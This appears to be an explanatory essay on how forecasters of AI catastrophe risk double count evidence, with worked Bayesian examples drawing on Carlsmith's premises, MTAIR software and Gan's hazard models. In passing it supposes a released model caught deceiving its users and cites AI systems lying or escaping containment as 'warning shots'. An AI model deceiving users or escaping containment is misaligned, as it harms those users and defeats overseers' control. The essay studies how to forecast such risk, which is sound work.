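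## How can double counting return inside an explicit model?

If an AI release has already influenced a probability in a belief network's tables, entering the release as an observation counts it again, even though the calculation is correct. The software can't detect this because the tables contain only the probability, such as a 34% risk, and not whether the forecaster estimated it before or after the release.

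### Updating a number that already includes the release

Suppose the forecaster from the worked example builds their network a week after the release, already knowing that testers caught the model deceiving its users. They put the risk of catastrophe at 34% for early arrival and 11.8% for late arrival, which correctly account for the deception. Then they also enter the deception as an observation, with its likelihood ratio of 1.2. The conditional risks rise to 38.2% and 13.8%, and the overall risk is 27.5% instead of 24.3%.

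A clean test result can lead to the same mistake. The overall risk should then be 17.9%, but if the conditional risks already reflect the good news, entering it again gives 15.0%, which is lower than the 16% from before the release.

Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) gives the example of a detective who suspects a rich lady because of an earring and hair found at the crime scene, and then treats the same items as further evidence against her.

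One remedy is to work out what the detective would have believed without the evidence, and start from there. The forecaster can do this by converting their 34% to odds and dividing by 1.2, which gives back the original 30%. But this works only if they know how much the deception moved them, and someone who was vaguely alarmed won't know this. Steele and Werndl admit that it isn't clear how to construct the beliefs someone would have had without the evidence.

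### A missing arrow between premises

Suppose a catastrophe requires a company to deploy a dangerous AI and everyone else to fail to stop it. Each of these is 80% likely if the industry is careless and 20% likely if it is careful, and the forecaster thinks a careless industry and a careful one are equally probable. Then a company releases a model with serious known faults, which is three times as likely if the industry is careless as if it is careful. The chance that the industry is careless rises from 50% to 75%.

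A forecaster who leaves carelessness out of the diagram will treat the two premises as independent, raise each from 50% to 65%, and multiply the two figures.

| | Risk before the release | Risk after it | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises linked through carelessness | 34% | 49% | 44% |
| Premises treated as independent | 25% | 42.25% | 69% |

Without the link, the estimated risk is too low both before and after the release, but the proportional increase is too large. Anyone who assumes that a company has deployed a dangerous AI should already suspect that the industry is careless, so the probability of the second premise given the first should rise only from 68% to 75%. A forecaster who raises it from 50% to 65% is partly counting carelessness twice. Leaving out the link also exaggerates the effect of good news. A release that was three times as likely from a *careful* industry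 should cut the risk by 44%, but cuts it by 51% without the link.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the source of the 5% estimate discussed earlier, Carlsmith warned that people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises in an argument have turned out true, and so may treat the premises as less closely related than they are.

### Adjusting for experts who saw the same release

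Some forecasters finish by adjusting their result towards expert opinion. Suppose the network gives 21.25%, and a new survey shows that experts' odds of catastrophe have risen by a factor of 1.42 since the spring. If the experts were reacting to the same release, multiplying the forecaster's odds by 1.42 counts it twice and gives the same 27.7% as before. Averaging the two estimates is safer, because if the experts are also at 21.25%, the average stays there.

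Even a forecaster who averages has to know what the experts' risk figure includes. The forum post *AGI x-risk timelines* argued that people should prepare for the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and cited a survey in which people working on AI risk gave a median risk of 30%. According to a footnote, this total already reflects the respondents' own timelines. Most of them presumably expected AGI more than ten years away, so their risk given AGI *within* ten years would probably be higher than 30%.

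That correction is reasonable, but its size should depend on when the respondents answered. If a release had already led them to shorten their timelines, their total would include some of the extra risk from early arrival, and a full correction would add that part again.

### Fitting a trend and then citing it as support

AI forecasters often fit a trend to the length of tasks that models can do. When a new model appears, they add it to the data, refit the trend, and may then observe that the new model is close to the trend. This is partly because they included the new model when they refit the trend.

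Climate scientists also worry about double counting. They know little about how strongly aerosols, small particles in the atmosphere, cool the planet, so they calibrate their models by choosing the cooling strength that best reproduces past temperatures. Many say that those temperatures can't then also confirm the model. Steele and Werndl disagree, and a small example with AI trends shows why.

Suppose a forecaster is comparing two views of AI progress. One is that task lengths will keep doubling at a steady rate, either every four months or every six. The other is that progress is slowing down, either mildly or sharply. The forecaster thinks all four versions are equally likely, and then a new model does well on long tasks.

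| Version | Chance beforehand | Probability of the result | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, doubling every four months | 25% | 48% | 60% |
| Steady, doubling every six months | 25% | 16% | 20% |
| Mild slowdown | 25% | 12% | 15% |
| Sharp slowdown | 25% | 4% | 5% |

The result calibrates the steady view by making four months three times as likely as six. It also confirms that view, raising its total probability from 50% to 80%, because the result had an average probability of 32% on the steady view and 8% on the slowdown view, a likelihood ratio of four. Both changes come from one use of Bayes' rule.

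Double counting would return if someone saw that the new model matches the refitted trend and multiplied the odds by four again, which would raise the steady view to 94%. A smaller mistake is to judge the steady view only by its best version, ignoring that steady growth could have meant doubling every six months. That comparison gives 48% against 8%, a ratio of six.

Steele and Werndl found legitimate cases in climate science of using the same data to set values within a model and to choose between models. In 2002 Harvey and Kaufmann compared models that included both natural and human influences on the climate with models that included only human ones. The temperature record let them halve the range of likely values for the cooling effect of aerosols. It also helped them choose between the two kinds of model, because all the best-fitting versions included natural influences.

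A model can also gain support because it fits the evidence with more plausible values. If two climate models match the past equally well, but only one has to assume that aerosols have an improbably strong effect, the match is stronger evidence for the other.

The philosopher John Worrall argues that in cases like these, scientists use some of the data to set the unknown values and the rest to confirm the model. Steele and Werndl reply that splitting the data this way can throw away useful information about those values. In the table, the forecaster uses the whole result for both purposes. This is legitimate because the chances in the second column don't yet reflect the result and the forecaster multiplies by its likelihood only once.

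That first condition is easy to break. If the forecaster considered steady growth only because it fitted the models released so far, giving it an equal chance beforehand and then citing those models as evidence would count them twice. The result also shows only that the steady view does better than the slowdown view, not that it is right. Progress might follow a pattern nobody has listed, and it is hard to say how probable the result would be under that pattern.

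Steele and Werndl later argue in *Model-Selection Theory* that a general ban on double counting is too crude. But their 2016 paper, *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, finds that cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out when fitting it, supports part of the case for keeping data separate. A forecaster can do something similar by fitting the trend to every AI model except the newest and checking how well it predicts that one.

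### Where a release would enter Carlsmith's premises

Few models of AI catastrophe are explicit enough to check for these failures. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), researchers in this field usually express uncertainty through narrative or a set of scenarios instead of probabilities.

Carlsmith's report is an exception. It estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

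- It becomes feasible to build AI that can plan, understands how to gain power, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power: 65%
- There are strong incentives to build it: 80%
- Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy: 40%
- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage: 65%
- This grows until humanity permanently loses power: 40%
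- That is an existential catastrophe: 95%

The product is 5.1%. An impressive release would affect the estimate through the first premise. If it raised that premise from 65% to 80%, the total would rise to 6.3%. If the forecaster then raised the third premise from 40% to 50% because "AI is moving so fast", the total would reach 7.9%, the same as if they had kept Carlsmith's other figures and treated such AI as *certain* to be feasible by 2070.

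Part of that second change might be justified. Carlsmith remarks that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling AI systems' objectives. If the release moves the likely date from 2060 to 2035, there will be much less time, and the probability of the third premise should rise. The first premise covers the whole period up to 2070, so it doesn't distinguish between those dates. A forecaster would have to divide that period into shorter ones and give the third premise a separate probability for each.

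Signs of deception also bear on the third premise. The report treats early cases of AI systems lying or escaping from containment as "warning shots", and as important evidence about how well current training methods work. But the report's estimate of 65% for the fourth premise is already based on the assumption that people will have seen a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure. One more should therefore hardly change that figure, though how well people respond to it could raise or lower the figure.

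*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives readers a clearer idea of when its total was estimated than of what information its premise estimates reflect. Carlsmith made the report public in April 2021 and wrote in a May 2022 note that the total was now above 10%, but gave no new figures for the premises there. The 65% for the first premise comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which drew on investigations at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. The report doesn't discuss that forecast, so readers can't tell which AI systems influenced it.

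### Turning the premises into software

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements about advanced AI, in software that could accept probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a later step, an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument. Users enter their own probabilities for the six premises, choose whether to include estimates from reviewers of Carlsmith's report, and add "outside view" considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe have been wrong. The software combines these using weights the user chooses.

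A new release could enter the model through the user's own probabilities, the reviewers' estimates, the outside view or the weights. The reviewers' estimates date from August 2022, so they can't already include a release from 2026. They are badly out of date, but a user can update them for a recent release without counting it twice. That would no longer be true if the project replaced them with a new survey.

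The outside view creates a different overlap, because Carlsmith had already tried to allow for two general doubts: that very specific visions of the future are usually wrong, and that the people Carlsmith talks to are unusually worried about AI. The software asks users to consider the accuracy of futurism as a separate outside view. Suppose Carlsmith would have said 7% without those doubts. Averaging 7% equally with an outside view of 1% gives 4%, but averaging Carlsmith's published 5% with the same 1% gives 3%. The extra reduction would come from counting the same doubts twice.

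*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* also acknowledges that its inputs are probably related in ways the software leaves out. It explains that the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the *covariance*, which measures how much two quantities tend to move together. The software treats the covariance as zero. In the example of the careless industry, the product of the averages is 25% and the covariance is 9 points, so the software would give 25% instead of the correct 34%.

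Changing the time frame in the software from 2070 to 2040 has no effect until the user re-enters the probabilities. The same is true of a newer tool from a 2026 AI Safety Camp project, which Herrington describes in *We made a map of the doom debate*. The tool divides the danger into a tree of possibilities, and users assign a probability to each branch. They can enter ranges instead of single numbers, but the recommended setting treats the ranges as independent, even though one release could easily shift several of them in the same direction.

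### A model of speed and risk from 2026

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) links the speed of AI development to the probability of catastrophe much more directly. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this progress takes 18 months.

Each month there is some chance of catastrophe, called the *hazard*. Part of it comes from using the current model, and part from training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is about 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

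That 75% is an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, and Gan scaled the hazard to match it. Gan also fitted the productivity of safety research to the Project's judgement that a system of risk limits would cut the probability to about 40%. Citing the model's 75% and 40% as support for the Project's judgements would therefore count those judgements twice, the same mistake as with the refitted trend. Gan's own results are about what follows from those judgements, for example that one policy could reduce the risk from 75% to 8%.

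If a release moved the automation of software engineering from 2030 to 2028, nothing in the model would change, because it measures time from that milestone. A release that suggested a faster takeoff could shorten the model's 18-month takeoff, but the 75% risk at full speed would stay the same unless somebody changed that too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same framework, tries a 36-month takeoff but holds the risk at full speed at 75%. A user who wants the risk to reflect a release must revise the 75% or wait for the AI Futures Project to do so. A user who adjusts the figure for a release that the Project's own revision already reflects could count that release twice.

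The papers are unusually clear about where their numbers come from. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes a table that labels each input as a target taken from the Project, an assumption, or a value fitted to something else. It also warns that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of catastrophe risk. The table dates the Project's judgements only to 2026, but the reference list of the companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives an access date of 25 October for the Project's forecasts. Because these papers share the same 75%, its appearance in several of them should count as only one judgement.

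### What to record before a release

The best protection against counting old evidence again is to write down the conditional risks before a model is released, along with how likely the release would be in each case. A forecaster who records "30% if early, 10% if late" on 1 March can update those figures on a model that comes out in April without counting it twice. They should keep the old figures so that they can start again if they find a mistake.

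Recording each input's date, source and the most recent release it takes into account also helps. Gan's table gives the source, but a modeller who borrows the 75% still needs to know which models the AI Futures Project had seen. Regular publication makes this easier. Kokotajlo (2026) tentatively planned to publish the Project's timelines every quarter, so a modeller could choose the last edition from before a release. A dated input can still be unreliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that uncertain assumptions about how fast AI can automate research dominate the results of one leading takeoff model, and that nobody has systematically replicated the model.

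Surveys should ask for conditional risks as well as totals. *AGI x-risk timelines* proposed asking people for the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and then for the probability of doom if it arrives in that year. A commenter suggested extending this to every year. With those answers and a full set of timelines, anyone could apply the range test described earlier.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, among other risks. For many of the questions, the institute also asked for forecasts under specific scenarios of AI progress. This helps separate beliefs about how fast AI will improve from beliefs about how dangerous it will be, but a scenario of rapid progress is not the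 same as an arrival date. To check a forecaster's overall estimate against their conditional answers, a reader would also need the probability they gave each scenario.

### Rumours between forecasters

Even a forecaster who keeps careful records may count a development twice by combining reports from people who have read the same news. *Agent-Encapsulated Bayesian Networks and the Rumor Problem* studies this problem using a sensor that sends its reading to two observers, who each report to a supervisor. A supervisor who treats the reports as independent counts the sensor's reading twice, and once more for each additional route from the sensor.

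Suppose an editor starts with a 30% chance of early arrival and asks Cara and Dev for advice. Both think the release favours early arrival by three to one. Cara also has a private survey that favours it by 1.5 to one, and Dev has sales figures that favour it by 1.2 to one. If the survey and the sales figures err independently, the correct ratio is 3 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 5.4, which makes early arrival 69.8% likely. But Cara and Dev report only their totals, 4.5 and 3.6. The editor multiplies these to get 16.2, which counts the release twice and puts early arrival at 87.4%. With the usual conditional risks, the estimated risk of catastrophe is then 27.5% instead of 24.0%.

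The solution in *Agent-Encapsulated Bayesian Networks and the Rumor Problem* is to send more information. An algorithm first checks who reports to whom to find every case where one source reaches the same person by separate routes. The observers then send joint probabilities of their own conclusions and the shared reading, so the supervisor can divide out the extra copy. Cara and Dev could do this informally by saying "4.5, including three from the release" and "3.6, including three from the release". The editor would multiply the totals and divide by three.

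Software agents may be able to track every route by which information reaches a forecast, but human forecasters talk informally, read each other's drafts and forget where they heard things.

### Combining estimates when nobody knows the overlap

Engineers who combine readings from several sensors often use *covariance intersection* when they can't trace the overlap between them. The method gives the estimates weights that add up to one, so combining two copies of the same estimate changes nothing. Shao and colleagues describe methods like this as trading information for consistency. A combined estimate is consistent if its stated precision is no higher than its actual precision, however closely the errors in the original estimates are related.

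Suppose two forecasters expect advanced AI in 2034 and 2038, each with a standard deviation of four years (a variance of 16). If their errors are independent, the average is 2036 with a variance of 8. Covariance intersection with equal weights also gives 2036 but keeps the variance at 16, which is correct if the errors are perfectly correlated and too high otherwise. If the correlation is 0.5, the correct variance is 12.

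For a single date, the method can waste information. Engineers usually choose the weights that minimize the variance, and those weights completely ignore the less precise forecaster, even if the difference in precision is slight.

For probabilities, the editor can do the equivalent by taking a weighted average of the logarithms of the likelihood ratios. With equal weights, this equals the square root of the two ratios' product. Cara's 4.5 and Dev's 3.6 then give about 4.02, which makes early arrival 63.3% likely, much closer to the correct 69.8% than the 87.4% from multiplying the ratios.

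The square root counts the release once, since the square root of 3 × 3 is 3. But it also weakens the evidence from the survey and the sales figures, which nobody had counted twice. Together they should contribute a ratio of 1.8, but the editor uses only 1.34, so the risk of catastrophe comes out at 22.7% instead of 24.0%. If Cara's and Dev's private evidence had pointed just as strongly to *late* arrival, the method would have discarded some of that reassurance and left the editor more worried than they should be.
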